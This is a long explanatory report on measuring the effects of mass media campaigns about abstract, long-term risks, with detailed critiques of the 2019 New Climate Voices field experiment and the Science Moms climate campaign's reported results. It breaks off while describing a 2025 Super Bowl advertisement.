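# How well mass media campaigns work on abstract, long-term risks

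## What counts as a campaign and how its effect is measured

A mass media campaign is an organized effort to change what a large population thinks or does by placing messages in media that people already use, such as television, radio, newspapers, billboards and websites. Governments, charities, companies and groups of scientists all run such campaigns. Wakefield, Loken and Hornik (2010), in their review of research on health campaigns, *Use of mass media campaigns to change health behaviour*, stressed that exposure is generally passive, meaning that people come across the message while watching or reading something else. Campaigns therefore reach people who would never look for the information, at a low cost per person, but many of those people ignore the message.

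Campaigns reach people through paid media and earned media. Paid media is advertising space that a campaign buys on television, online, in print or outdoors. Earned media is coverage that a campaign, event or protest gets from news outlets or public sharing without paying for it. Campaigns that buy advertising choose the wording, the audience and the number of repetitions. People who stage a protest or publish a report don't have that control, because editors and social media users decide whether to pass the message on and what to say about it.

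Most of what researchers know about campaigns comes from health. Wakefield and colleagues' review found strong evidence of benefit for tobacco campaigns, and for road safety campaigns where police enforcement ran alongside the advertising. It found moderate evidence for immunization and little for alcohol. Smokers already know people with lung disease, and they gain years of life by quitting. Climate change, antibiotic resistance, pandemics and asteroid impacts are harder subjects because the audience has less experience of them and, in most cases, less to gain by acting.

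### What makes a risk abstract and long-term

A risk is abstract and long-term to the extent that people have not experienced the harm themselves, its probability is small or unclear, and the benefits of acting go to others or to later generations. Few risks have all three features fully.

| Risk | Personal experience | Probability | Who gains from action now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Common for heat, floods and fires, though no single event displays the whole | Warming is certain; the damage in a given place and decade is not | Largely people elsewhere and later generations |
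| Antibiotic resistance (bacteria evolving to survive the drugs) | Rare, and a patient may never learn why a treatment failed | Rising, but nobody can state what one prescription adds | Other patients, mostly future ones |
| Pandemics | Nearly universal since COVID-19, rare before it | High over a century, unclear for any given year | Whoever is alive when the next one comes |
| Asteroid impact | Almost none | Very small, but astronomers can estimate it | Almost certainly later generations |

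Asteroid impacts come closest to a purely abstract, long-term risk. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated the paths of five million objects over 150 years and counted three collisions with Earth. Scaled to the 22,800 or so objects wider than 140 meters that probably exist, the yearly chance of an impact is about 9 in 100,000, or one impact in 11,000 years. One more collision in the simulation would have raised the figure to 12 in 100,000, and one fewer would have lowered it to 6. Over a 71-year life the chance is about 0.6%, which is higher than a given person's chance of being struck by lightning. This deliberately compares an impact anywhere on Earth with an event in one person's life, and an asteroid at the small end of the range could fall in the ocean and kill nobody.

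Climate change fits the description of an abstract, long-term risk less well than campaigners often assume. van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the literature and found that most people in opinion polls already place climate change in the present and near home, and that making it feel closer does not reliably lead them to do more about it. They found little support for the popular theory that people fail to act because climate change seems remote in place and time, and that campaigns should therefore bring it closer. A campaign built on this theory may spend its money correcting a perception that most of its audience does not have.

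### From exposure to policy

Evaluators usually picture a campaign's effect as a chain. It begins with exposure, meaning that the message appeared in front of someone, and recall, meaning that the person remembers it. Belief and salience come next. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person thinks are important, which is different from what they believe about it. Someone can be sure that bacteria are becoming resistant to antibiotics and never think about it. The next step is policy support, the share of people who say they favor a specific government action or spending. Behavior follows, which covers what people do, from going without an unneeded prescription to writing to a legislator. The last step is policy, the law or budget that a government adopts.

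A campaign's effects tend to shrink at each step from motivation to behavior to health. *Randomised and non-randomised studies* (Schmidt, 2017) illustrates this with invented figures for a campaign to promote exclusive breastfeeding. The campaign might have to reach 90% of its audience to raise the share who feel motivated from 20% to 70%. The share who actually breastfeed exclusively might then rise from 20% to 50%, and the prevalence of diarrhea might fall from 10% to 8%. These are changes of 50, 30 and 2 percentage points. The 2-point drop in diarrhea would still be a public health success, though a change that small in motivation would be a failure.

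A campaign may also change one step in the intended chain of effects without changing the next. Between 1998 and 2004 the US Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a national campaign against youth drug use. According to Wakefield and colleagues, the advertisements improved how parents talked with their children about drugs. But parents did not monitor their children more closely, and a national evaluation found no improvement in young people's attitudes to marijuana or their use of it.

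An issue can also become more salient without a matching change in people's beliefs about it. In *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) had voters in Tallahassee, Florida, read local newspaper stories about state politics in a laboratory. Of those who read the stories, 33% named the state budget as Florida's most important issue, compared with 23% of those who did not. The share who thought the budget problems were serious was only about 5 points higher among readers. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the laboratory sample of 417 people was too small to rule out a real change.

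Policy can change even when public belief does not. *Using Theory to Design Evaluations of Communication Campaigns* (Hornik and Yanovitzky, 2003) describes Yanovitzky's research on drunk driving, which found little direct link between news coverage and what individuals believed. Coverage was correlated with later legislation, and the legislation with less drunk driving and fewer deaths. Lobbying could have produced both the coverage and the laws. Still, an evaluation that only surveyed drivers would have missed any effect the coverage had through legislation.

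A campaign's measured effect also depends on what evaluators measure and when. After a measles campaign in the Philippines, the share of children fully vaccinated by their first birthday rose from 32% to 56%. The share fully vaccinated by their second birthday rose from 54% to 65%, less than half the gain. In an American smoking-prevention program that Hornik and Yanovitzky also cite, the weekly smoking rate was only 0.6 points lower among pupils who got media messages on top of school lessons than among those who got the lessons alone. By grades 10 to 12, two years after the program had ended, the gap was 7.6 points.

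### Study designs and how each misleads

A message test is a survey experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to see a message or not and question them immediately afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from sampling error, so any difference in their answers beyond that error comes from the message. The design is quick and cheap, and campaign staff also use it in pretesting to choose among drafts. It can establish that a message influences people who pay attention to it. In a survey, though, everyone assigned to see the message gets it, nothing competes with it, and no time passes before the questions.

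Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared the effect of reading news in a survey with the effect of media coverage of the same news. In spring 2007 the trustees of Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, were about to announce that its money would run out well before that of Social Security, the public pension program. In two national surveys taken before the announcement, randomly chosen respondents read the essential facts. The share who knew which program would run short first was 15 points higher among them than among other respondents in one survey and 22 points higher in the other. The announcement then drew 54 newspaper and television stories. Among people who had not read the facts in the survey, correct answers went from 47% to 45% in one survey and from 35% to 38% in the other. Neither change was distinguishable from zero.

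Some people did learn the facts. Respondents whose main news source had reported them gained about 13 points relative to the rest. In the other survey, college graduates, whom the researchers treated as likely news readers, gained about 9. Both estimates were significant only by a lenient statistical test. Even in these groups, beliefs about how much trouble Medicare was in did not reliably change.

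Jerit and colleagues made a similar comparison, using random assignment both in the laboratory and at home. Some voters read the stories in the laboratory, and others received a free Sunday subscription to the newspaper that printed them and later got a questionnaire by mail. Across 17 questions, the laboratory effects were about 3 points larger on average. The salience of the budget rose 10 points in the laboratory but did not jump among subscribers. The delay before subscribers answered explains part of the difference. Among those who returned the questionnaire early, three of the four clearest gaps between laboratory and home faded, but the gap in salience remained.

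The subscription study was a field experiment, a randomized test in which the campaign reaches people in ordinary life. Researchers often assign whole areas to receive a campaign or not, since it is hard to keep a television advertisement from individual households. In *Evaluating Media Campaigns*, an expert panel on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's public education campaign concluded that randomized experiments would measure its effects most validly, despite high initial costs. Schmidt adds that randomized trials are the only design fit for measuring small effects in whole communities. In every other design, hidden differences between the places or periods being compared distort the result, and interviewing more people does not reduce this.

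These experiments are expensive and can fail. Schmidt puts the minimum at four to six areas in each group. People in the same area also tend to resemble each other, so 100 interviews in one town provide less information than 100 spread over a country. The planners of a large tuberculosis trial underestimated this resemblance, and after spending $15 million they had results too imprecise to interpret.

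Hornik and Yanovitzky raise a different objection. They argue that big campaigns often work through every channel at once, including professional bodies, news coverage and conversation, so an experiment that tightly controls exposure may remove what makes them effective. This objection is stronger against experiments that assign individuals than against those that assign whole regions. But even regional experiments will miss the effect of a change in national law, because it applies to both the campaign and comparison regions.

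When advertising runs nationwide, there may be no unexposed group for comparison, so evaluators use a before-and-after study, which compares outcomes before the campaign with those after it. Other things that happen in between can also affect those outcomes. Schmidt gives the example of handwashing advertising during the 2009 influenza pandemic, when general anxiety about the disease was changing people's habits anyway.

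A controlled before-and-after study also follows a similar place without the campaign. Suppose the share of people who know that antibiotics do not cure colds rises from 40% to 46% in the campaign region and from 41% to 45% in its neighbor. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 2 percentage points. This estimate is right only if both regions would have changed by the same amount without the campaign. Schmidt finds such studies most convincing when both places start at about the same level and the comparison place changes very little. They mislead when officials choose a region because it has just had a bad year, since its figures would probably have improved anyway. Repeated measurements in both places help to reveal this problem.

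A tracking survey is a poll repeated over time, without a comparison group that the campaign didn't reach. It measures trends in opinion and how many people remember the advertisements. The memory data are at least partly reliable. Southwell, Barmada and colleagues (2002), in *Can we measure encoded exposure?*, mixed bogus anti-drug advertisements with real ones and found that young people and parents were much more likely to recognize the real ones. Average recognition also rose with airtime, with a correlation of 0.82 among young people and 0.53 among parents (1 would be a perfect match).

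Evaluators make a mistake when they compare people who recall a campaign with people who do not and credit the difference to the campaign. *Effectiveness of 'Mois sans tabac 2016'*, an evaluation of a French anti-smoking campaign, acknowledges that smokers who already want to quit may be more likely to notice advertisements about quitting. The link between exposure and attempts to quit remained after an adjustment for motivation, but such an adjustment can only cover traits that the questionnaire asked about. For this reason, *An exploratory review of HIV prevention mass media campaigns* recommends using series of measurements from before and after a campaign as the main evidence of its effects, and one-off surveys only to measure awareness.

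Campaigns and their funders commonly report how often an advertisement appeared, how many clicks it drew, or what share of poll respondents remember it. These figures measure exposure and recall, but without a comparison group they are not evidence that the campaign changed beliefs, policy support or behavior.

### Backlash and polarization

Backlash is movement of an audience away from the position a message argues for. Polarization is a widening gap between groups. Suppose that 70% of one party's voters and 40% of another's favor a carbon tax, and that only a campaign affects their views. If support goes to 76% and 42%, the gap grows from 30 points to 34, so opinion has polarized even though both parties' voters moved toward the message. If support goes to 76% and 37%, there is also backlash, because the second party's voters moved away from the message. If the parties are of equal size,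 average support still rises from 55% to 56.5%, so the campaign would look successful in a poll that reports only the total.

A partisan cue can produce either result. It signals which party or leader holds a position, and people use it to choose their own. A politician who presents an advertisement gives this cue regardless of the script.

Backlash seems to be uncommon in controlled tests. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) ran three large survey experiments under conditions theoretically favorable to backlash and found none. In a later experiment, reported in *Confronting Core Issues*, researchers used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each participant's most deeply held positions. Attitudes hardened only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

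Some health campaigns outside the survey also appear to have backfired. Wakefield and colleagues report that young people with high exposure to the tobacco company Philip Morris's campaign against youth smoking had stronger intentions to smoke, possibly because it presented smoking as something for adults. Similar but weaker evidence exists for the federal anti-drug campaign. Both findings come from comparing more and less exposed people, and are subject to the difficulties of that method.

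### How a real effect disappears in a survey

A message might move opinion by 4 points when researchers make people watch it, but reach 30% of the public in ordinary life. If half the effect is lost by the next survey, the population has moved by 4 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.6 points, leaving aside anything that viewers pass on to their friends. This shrinking of a campaign's effect over time after exposure is called decay. Half is a plausible loss, though measured rates vary a good deal.

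How many people would a study need to detect that? The standard formula for comparing two groups of equal size is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of people in each group, p is the share who hold the opinion, and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a true effect at 80% (the power). With opinion near 50%, the formula reduces to 3.92 / d².

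| Situation | Effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone watches, questions straight afterwards | 4 points | 2,450 |
| Everyone watches, questions after half has decayed | 2 points | 9,800 |
| 30% watch, questions straight afterwards | 1.2 points | 27,200 |
| 30% watch, questions after half has decayed | 0.6 points | 109,000 |

An effect about one-seventh as large needs a sample 44 times as big. Researchers can't avoid this by interviewing only the 30% whom the message reached, because they can't tell which members of the comparison group it would have reached. The figures also assume that researchers assign individuals to the campaign or comparison group. If they instead assign whole towns and interview 100 people in each, the last figure doubles to about 217,000, even if differences between towns account for just 1% of the variation in opinion.

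Surveying the same people before and after a campaign reduces the sample needed to measure its effect. If their earlier answers predict their later ones with a correlation of 0.8, the required sample falls from 109,000 to about 39,000. In *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017) judge that common designs are often prohibitively expensive, and show that combining several improvements can greatly reduce the cost.

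Commercial advertisers have the same difficulty measuring effects, even though they have sales records and far more data. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzed 25 large field experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. The range of uncertainty around the return on investment was typically more than 100 percentage points wide.

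An ordinary opinion poll interviews about 1,000 people. Two such polls, one before a campaign and one after, can reliably detect a change of about 6 percentage points. If the true change is 0.6 points, the difference between the polls will be statistically significant about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if the campaign had no effect. A significant difference must be at least 4.4 points, seven times the true change, and more than a fifth of significant differences will wrongly suggest that the campaign backfired. Yet in a country of 50 million adults, 0.6 points is 300,000 people. Most campaign surveys are far too small to detect an effect of this size, so if one finds no significant change, the campaign may have failed or may have done about as well as a campaign realistically can.

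## Conservative speakers in online climate advertising, 2019

From July 19 to August 20, 2019, a campaign called New Climate Voices bought advertising about climate change in two US congressional districts. Its speakers and the voters it wanted to reach were on the political right. It is one of the few climate campaigns that researchers have tested in a field experiment, with advertising in some ZIP codes (postal areas) and none in others. Matthew Goldberg, Abel Gustafson, Seth Rosenthal and Anthony Leiserowitz, from Yale University and the University of Cincinnati, published the results in *Nature Climate Change* in 2021 as *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising*.

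### The speakers and the reasoning behind them

The campaign had four speakers. Katharine Hayhoe is a climate scientist and an evangelical Christian. Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general, described rising seas at at least 19 military bases. Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina, argued that climate action need not mean bigger government. Jerry Taylor, a Republican who ran the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank, explained why he no longer thought climate change was a hoax. Partnership for Responsible Growth's *Conservatives Speak on Climate* lists six videos. Three are by Hayhoe, including one about faith and two that mostly explain the science.

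The researchers chose these speakers based on social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their identity from the groups they belong to and take the group's views as a guide to their own. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*, when Inglis first entered Congress, he knew only that Al Gore wanted action on the issue and didn't look into it further. He was responding to a partisan cue, and the campaign tried to provide one with the opposite effect.

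*Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning* (Carpenter and Cruz, 2026) reports survey experiments that tested one explanation of why such a cue might work. People may take an argument from the other party as a personal attack, and become less defensive when it comes from their own side. Participants read the same case for a 10% federal tax on meat, randomly attributed to a conservative, liberal or politically neutral source. Sources that shared the reader's politics were more persuasive, and a feeling of "we" with the source helped to explain why. In the pair's earlier study, however, the conservative source did not produce that feeling in Republicans, so a conservative label may not be enough.

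Earlier research gave some reason to expect that the campaign would change beliefs, but less reason to expect that it would increase support for policy. *Counteracting climate denial* (Mendy, Karlsson and Lindvall, 2024) reviewed 65 articles published up to 2021. In the experiments it covered, conservative politicians, military sources and an evangelical scientist had raised belief, concern or political support in some audiences, but trusted speakers did not reliably increase support for political action. Religious arguments did not significantly change conservatives' beliefs. Physics World reported that when students watched a talk by Hayhoe, it seemed to make no difference whether they saw a longer version with a Christian framework or a shorter one with only the facts. The speaker, or the institution that hosts the talk, may matter more than the religious content.

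### Where the advertisements ran and who saw them

The two districts, both competitive, were Missouri's 2nd, near St. Louis, and Georgia's 7th, near Atlanta. Goldberg told The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarizes research for reporters, that people in politically mixed groups are easier to persuade because they more often encounter views unlike their own. The campaign was therefore likely to work better in these districts than in less mixed ones.

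Within the districts, the advertising company Centro combined voter records with statistical models to find moderate skeptics, people who neither accepted climate change nor firmly denied it. *How Trusted Messengers in Digital Ads Can Overcome Climate Change Skepticism* (Etter-Krause, 2021) gives the company's own account. Centro showed these voters long and short videos on Facebook, YouTube and other sites, then banner advertisements. The voters saw the campaign about seven times each on average.

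The researchers randomly assigned ZIP codes to receive the advertising or not. They surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterwards, using text messages, an online panel and automated calls to landlines. The later survey had 800 people from each set of ZIP codes, and included 540 Republicans, 418 Democrats, 502 independents and 140 people with no stated affiliation.

### What moved

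The table gives the later survey's results as The Journalist's Resource reported them. The margins of error are rough calculations that assume that half of each party's respondents lived in each set of ZIP codes and that the researchers had assigned people individually.

| Group and belief | With ads | Without ads | Difference and 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans: global warming is real | 40% | 33% | 7 ± 8 |
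| Republicans: humans cause it | 29% | 19% | 10 ± 7 |
| Republicans: it will harm future generations | 41% | 25% | 16 ± 8 |
| Democrats: global warming is real | 93% | 87% | 6 ± 6 |
| Democrats: humans cause it | 85% | 76% | 9 ± 8 |

Etter-Krause also reports that the importance Republicans gave to global warming rose by 11 points, their worry about it by 13, and their expectation of personal harm by 12.

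The study compared residents of ZIP codes where the advertisements ran with residents of ZIP codes where they did not, although news reports described it as comparing people who saw the videos with people who did not. Comparing areas avoids the bias of comparing people who noticed a campaign with people who did not, but the figures for the treated areas include residents who never saw the advertisements. An average of seven views per voter doesn't show how many people saw none. If the advertisements reached only half of the Republicans surveyed in the treated areas, a 16-point difference between areas would require a 32-point change among those they reached.

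The Democratic results don't fit the theory well. On human causation, the two groups differed by 9 points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans, although the speakers had been chosen for Republicans and Centro was looking for skeptics. Democrats may have seen the videos and found them convincing too. That would be consistent with Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), whose *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* found that climate messages work about equally well across parties. Or the treated ZIP codes may have had more people who already accepted climate science. The researchers ran the first survey partly to guard against other explanations, and the two groups were similar in age, sex and political leaning.

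The experiment also did not isolate the effect of a conservative speaker, because the comparison group got no advertising rather than the same facts from, say, a liberal scientist. Any effect can therefore be attributed only to the campaign as a whole, including its facts, speakers and repetition.

### How precise the results are

The least certain Republican result is the one on whether global warming is real. With about 270 Republicans in each group, a 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 1-point fall to a 15-point rise. The same calculation gives a range of 3 to 17 points for human causation and 8 to 24 points for harm to future generations, which is the only one of the three ranges comfortably above zero.

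Assignment by ZIP code widens all of these ranges, because neighbors tend to resemble one another and a few unusual ZIP codes landing in the same group can produce a difference that has nothing to do with advertising. The usual correction multiplies the margin of error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of respondents per ZIP code and ρ is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between ZIP codes. Suppose the 540 Republicans came from 30 ZIP codes, 18 in each, and that ρ was 0.05. The margins would grow by about 36%, and the three results would become 7 ± 11, 10 ± 10 and 16 ± 11. If ρ was only 0.01, the margins would grow by about 8%. The finding on future generations survives either assumption, while the one on human causation becomes borderline under the first.

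In *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire*, Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues (2021) independently reanalyzed the data at the Toyota Research Institute and reproduced the 7-point Republican difference. Their independence matters because the original researchers had helped to develop the videos. It also matters because one of the original funders, according to Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick*, was Fenton Communications, which Partnership for Responsible Growth names as part of the team that tested the videos. But the reanalysis used the same 1,600 interviews, so it could not remove their sampling error.

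Harinen and colleagues also concluded that the campaign backfired among white and middle-aged people. They trained a model to predict how each person would respond, divided the sample into tenths by predicted response, and compared treated and untreated people within each tenth. Belief that global warming is happening was 45 points lower among treated people in the tenth with the worst predicted response and 64 points higher in the tenth with the best.

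Effects of that size from a month of online advertising are hard to believe, and the method probably inflated them. The team drew each new sample from the original respondents with replacement, so the same person could appear several times, and then split the sample into training and testing sets. On average, more than half of the entries in a testing set would have had a copy in the training set, so the model was partly tested on the same data used to train it.

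Their simpler regressions show little evidence of backlash. Among white respondents, belief was 0.8 points lower with the advertisements, with a margin of error of about 5 points. It was 6 points lower among people aged 45 to 54 and 8 points lower among those aged 55 to 64, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Belief was 22 points higher among Black respondents and 26 points higher among those in the "other" ethnic category, which is strange for a campaign aimed at conservative skeptics. Both groups were small, and people of the same ethnicity often live in the same ZIP codes, so a few places could account for much of this pattern.

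The most likely interpretation is that the campaign moved some Republicans, but by less than the published figures. Small studies tend to overstate the effects they detect, and these effects are larger than those found after much heavier exposure. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid young Americans to follow five progressive-minded creators for about five months during the 2024 election campaign. Participants watched about 11 to 15 videos from each creator, and their policy attitudes shifted by about 0.1 standard deviations, which the researchers considered more than typical campaign outreach achieves. On the same scale, the three Republican differences in the table are roughly 0.15, 0.23 and 0.34, after about seven exposures. Climate beliefs may be easier to change than policy positions, particularly among people selected for being undecided,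 but the gap is still a reason for caution.

### What the experiment left open

None of the six reported gains among Republicans was in policy support. According to Grist, researchers regard worry as one of the strongest signs that a person will support climate policy, so the 13-point gain in worry is encouraging but indirect evidence. Goldberg and colleagues cautioned that changes in basic beliefs do not always change policy support or behavior.

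The researchers did not measure how long the effects lasted. Goldberg told ABC News that online advertisements rarely persuade people for long because viewers engage with them only briefly (Jacobo, 2021, *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis*). The experiment also does not show how the advertisements would work in strongly Republican districts, where neighbors and local politicians would be less likely to reinforce the message.

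### Later campaigns with similar speakers or messages

No direct replication of New Climate Voices seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest later field test, analyzed in *Not Getting the Message on Climate* (Carnes and Henderson, 2025), was a large postcard campaign by an established nonprofit that promotes conservative solutions to climate change. The postcards used messages that had worked in survey experiments, but they did not change key climate attitudes.

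Carnes and Henderson then tested the same postcards in a survey experiment. The cards changed attitudes only when participants had to pay attention to them. In another real campaign, the researchers added scratch-off panels to attract attention, but these cards did no better than ordinary ones. Postcards are a weaker medium than repeated video, so these results don't refute the 2019 experiment. They do suggest that inattention is a serious obstacle for any campaign that takes its messages from survey research.

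Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tested a better-known speaker, Donald Trump, in COVID-19 vaccine advertising. For *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, they assembled a 27-second video of him recommending the vaccine on Fox News. In October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 showing it on YouTube in 1,014 randomly chosen counties that leaned toward Trump, reaching about 6 million people. They counted vaccinations instead of asking about beliefs.

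The estimated gain was 103 vaccinations per county, or about one per dollar of advertising. Larsen and colleagues randomized counties and calculated uncertainty at that level. The 95% range was wide, from a loss of about 52 vaccinations to a gain of about 257. The estimate was even weaker when they measured vaccination as a share of residents and gave larger counties more weight. The effect also seemed smaller in the counties where Trump had the most support, the opposite of what a simple theory of in-group speakers would predict. This adds to the doubt about whether the New Climate Voices results would hold in strongly Republican districts.

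*How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that Voelkel and colleagues plan to test the most effective climate messages from their survey experiments in field experiments.

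## Science Moms: a paid climate campaign at national scale

Science Moms is much larger than New Climate Voices, but the evidence about its effects is weaker. In its advertisements, climate scientists who are also mothers talk about what warming will do to their children. The Potential Energy Coalition, a nonprofit that applies commercial marketing methods to climate change, launched the campaign in January 2021. John Marshall, a former marketing executive, and Daniel Schrag, a Harvard geologist, founded the coalition.

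### The audience, the speakers and the money

The campaign mainly targets politically moderate suburban women, many of them in swing states. A survey that the coalition commissioned in 2019 found that 83% of mothers were very or somewhat worried about global warming, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They're climate scientists. They're mothers. Now they're joining the battle* (2021). The coalition then ran randomized tests of its messages. Women responded most, especially mothers and Hispanic women, and Marshall described men as "basically useless" in Widdicombe's *The Moms Who Are Battling Climate Change* (2021).

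Marshall also wanted to avoid polarization. In Harvard Magazine's *Making Voters Care About Climate Change* (2021), he compared opinion on climate change to a barbell and argued that any message seen as liberal creates an opponent at the other end. The speakers therefore appeal to the audience as parents. They include the atmospheric scientists Emily Fischer and Melissa Burt, the oceanographer Joellen Russell, and Katharine Hayhoe, who also spoke for New Climate Voices. The scientists volunteered their time.

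The first advertisements, about children's future, ran on television and online in six states on a $10 million budget. MediaPost's *Science Moms Promote Clean Energy* describes a later $2 million series that promoted clean energy and included a spot called "Smoking Bus". In spring 2024 the campaign warned that pollution harms children's developing lungs. That summer it began to call floods, fires and storms "unnatural disasters". The coalition also sought unpaid coverage by placing the scientists on local news and briefing weather reporters.

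The coalition as a whole spent $11.4 million in 2021, $21.6 million in 2022 and $27.0 million in 2023, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Potential Energy Coalition Inc*. Impala, a database of charities, lists $36.7 million for 2024. The total is about $97 million over four years, though some of it paid for research and other campaigns.

### What rose, and how the coalition measured it

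Most of the published results come from a funder, the Arthur Vining Davis Foundations (AVDF), which gave the coalition two grants of $1 million and has since awarded a third. AVDF (2025) reported that support for immediate climate action among suburban women had risen by 9.4 percentage points, or 21.4% over the baseline, by the end of 2024. Support must therefore have gone from about 44% to 53%.

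Marshall told Harvard Magazine that the coalition uses control groups to test messages and polls to track campaigns after launch. The table sorts the main results in AVDF's reports by these two methods.

| Result | Reported size | Probable method |
|---|---|---|
| Support among suburban women by the end of 2024 | +9.4 points | Tracking survey |
| Strong support in five states, spring 2024 | +7.1 points | Tracking survey |
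| Support after the phrase "unnatural disasters" | +9.8 points, or +12.2 among conservatives | Message test |
| Response to climate messages after two hurricanes | About twice as large | Randomized tests, as AVDF states |
| Support in Georgia and North Carolina, October 2024 | +9 points | Unclear |

AVDF does not state how the coalition measured the 9.4-point rise. The same report mentions randomized trials, but as part of the market research behind the campaign. The figure is given as a rise over a baseline by a certain date, which suggests a tracking survey. If so, it includes the effect of everything else that changed these women's minds.

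The coalition has acknowledged this difficulty in another campaign. After three months of its "Powered by Michigan" advertising in 2023, the share of people in the state who strongly supported clean energy had risen from 35% to 51%. The coalition credited the campaign with only about half of the rise, according to AVDF (2024), which doesn't explain how it reached that estimate. According to the same report, Meta, the owner of Facebook, had agreed to a joint study of how well climate campaigns work on its platform. The study could be a field experiment, but AVDF's two later reports contain no results from it.

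AVDF also reports changes in behavior. According to its 2025 report, 176,000 more people took direct policy action and 190,000 more took part in community organizing. By 2026 the coalition had linked the campaign to about 1.9 million additional actions, from writing letters to installing heat pumps. Neither report describes a comparison group for these counts.

### Do the totals agree?

AVDF has published three figures for the number of strong supporters the campaign added: about 500,000 in July 2024, 582,000 in March 2025 and 564,000 in July 2026. AVDF (2026) describes the last figure as the gain over four years, to a total of 2.84 million. If that is a net gain, the campaign started with about 2.28 million strong supporters. But the same report gives totals of 1.76 million for 2024 and 2.86 million for 2025, so the number would have fallen by about 520,000 and then risen by 1.1 million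 in a single year. That fall would conflict with the two earlier reports, in which AVDF said the campaign had already added about half a million supporters.

The coalition may have calculated the 564,000 supporters by multiplying the 9.4-point rise in support by the number of people reached, rather than by subtracting one count from another. AVDF reports that the campaigns reached six million people during 2024 and 2025, and 9.4% of six million is exactly 564,000. If the coalition did this, no fall in the early years is needed to explain the figure, and it adds no evidence beyond the 9.4-point rise.

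The jump between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain. In an audience of six million, 1.1 million people is 18 percentage points. Yet in the coalition's own polling, summarized in The Rockefeller Foundation's *New Potential Energy Study Commissioned by Rockefeller Foundation* (2026), the share of Americans worried about climate change barely moved, from 65% in 2023 to 64% in late 2025.

Part of the change could come from how the coalition counts, since the total depends on which states it includes. Florida and Colorado were among the six states in 2021, but the spring 2024 campaign left them out and added Georgia. Leaving out a state as populous as Florida could lower the total by hundreds of thousands without anyone changing their mind. New question wording or a different definition of "moderate" could have a similar effect.

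With 1,000 women in each survey and an audience of six million, sampling error could also shift the count by about 260,000 people, nearly half of the claimed four-year gain. Two major hurricanes, the Los Angeles wildfires and a change of president all happened between the 2024 and 2025 counts, and any of them could have moved moderate women toward climate action, with or without advertising.

### The cost of a supporter

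According to AVDF, the cost per new strong supporter fell from $42 in 2021 to $19 in 2024. The usual calculation is

cost per supporter = spending / (people reached × rise in support)

Suppose a campaign spends $10 million to reach six million people, and support among them rises by 4 points. That is 240,000 more supporters, at about $42 each. If the advertising caused only half of the rise, the campaign spent about $83 for each supporter it gained. The calculated cost per supporter can therefore fall because the advertisements improved, because airtime became cheaper, or because opinion was rising for other reasons.

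The cost per supporter also depends on which spending counts. At $19 each, the $36.7 million the coalition spent in 2024 would have bought 1.9 million supporters, more than three times the 582,000 it reported gaining over four years. The $19 figure must leave out most of the coalition's budget, and it probably covers only the advertising for this campaign. Dividing all of the coalition's spending from 2021 to 2024 by 582,000 gives about $166 per supporter, which is too high because the money also paid for other work. But neither figure includes the value of the services that agencies and media companies donate to the coalition.

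The fall from $42 to $19 is weak evidence that the campaign became more efficient, because there was no comparison group. Larsen and colleagues' estimate of about one COVID-19 vaccination per dollar was imprecise, but it came from a comparison of randomly chosen counties.

### Advertising after extreme weather

In October 2024, after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, the campaign increased its advertising in Georgia and North Carolina and raised money for disaster relief. AVDF reports a 9-point gain in support at a cost of $9.76 per new supporter. That was about half the average cost for that year, even though election campaigns were driving up the price of airtime. AVDF also reports that in randomized trials, audiences were twice as receptive to climate messages after extreme weather, with no backlash.

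Random assignment makes each of these trials a fair measure of a message's effect at that moment, but not of how the effect differs between moments. October 2024 differed from other months both in its weather and because a presidential election was weeks away. "Twice as receptive" is also hard to interpret without the two effects being compared, because it could describe effects of 1 and 2 points or of 5 and 10.

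In 2025, AVDF reported that the audience's receptiveness doubled after a disaster, but in 2026 it reported that rapid-response messages performed twice as well as standard ones. The second result could be due to the messages' wording as well as their timing. This matters because a campaign can write such messages at any time but has to wait for a disaster.

Living somewhere dangerous does not seem to be enough to make people easier to persuade. The coalition's early research found no difference in this between people in flood zones and people on high ground. If the 2024 result is right, a recent disaster is what matters, and the extra effect may fade as people stop thinking about it. AVDF reports no later measurement.

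### Viewers, reactions and scans

The campaign got its widest publicity from "By the Time", an advertisement that ran during the Super Bowl in February 2025. It was the first climate advertisement by a nonprofit during the game. The 30-second version follows a girl from birth to college and warns that by then it may be too late to leave her the world her parents promised (Frost, 2025, *‘Science Moms’*). The advertisement also directed viewers to a fund for victims of the Los Angeles wildfires.

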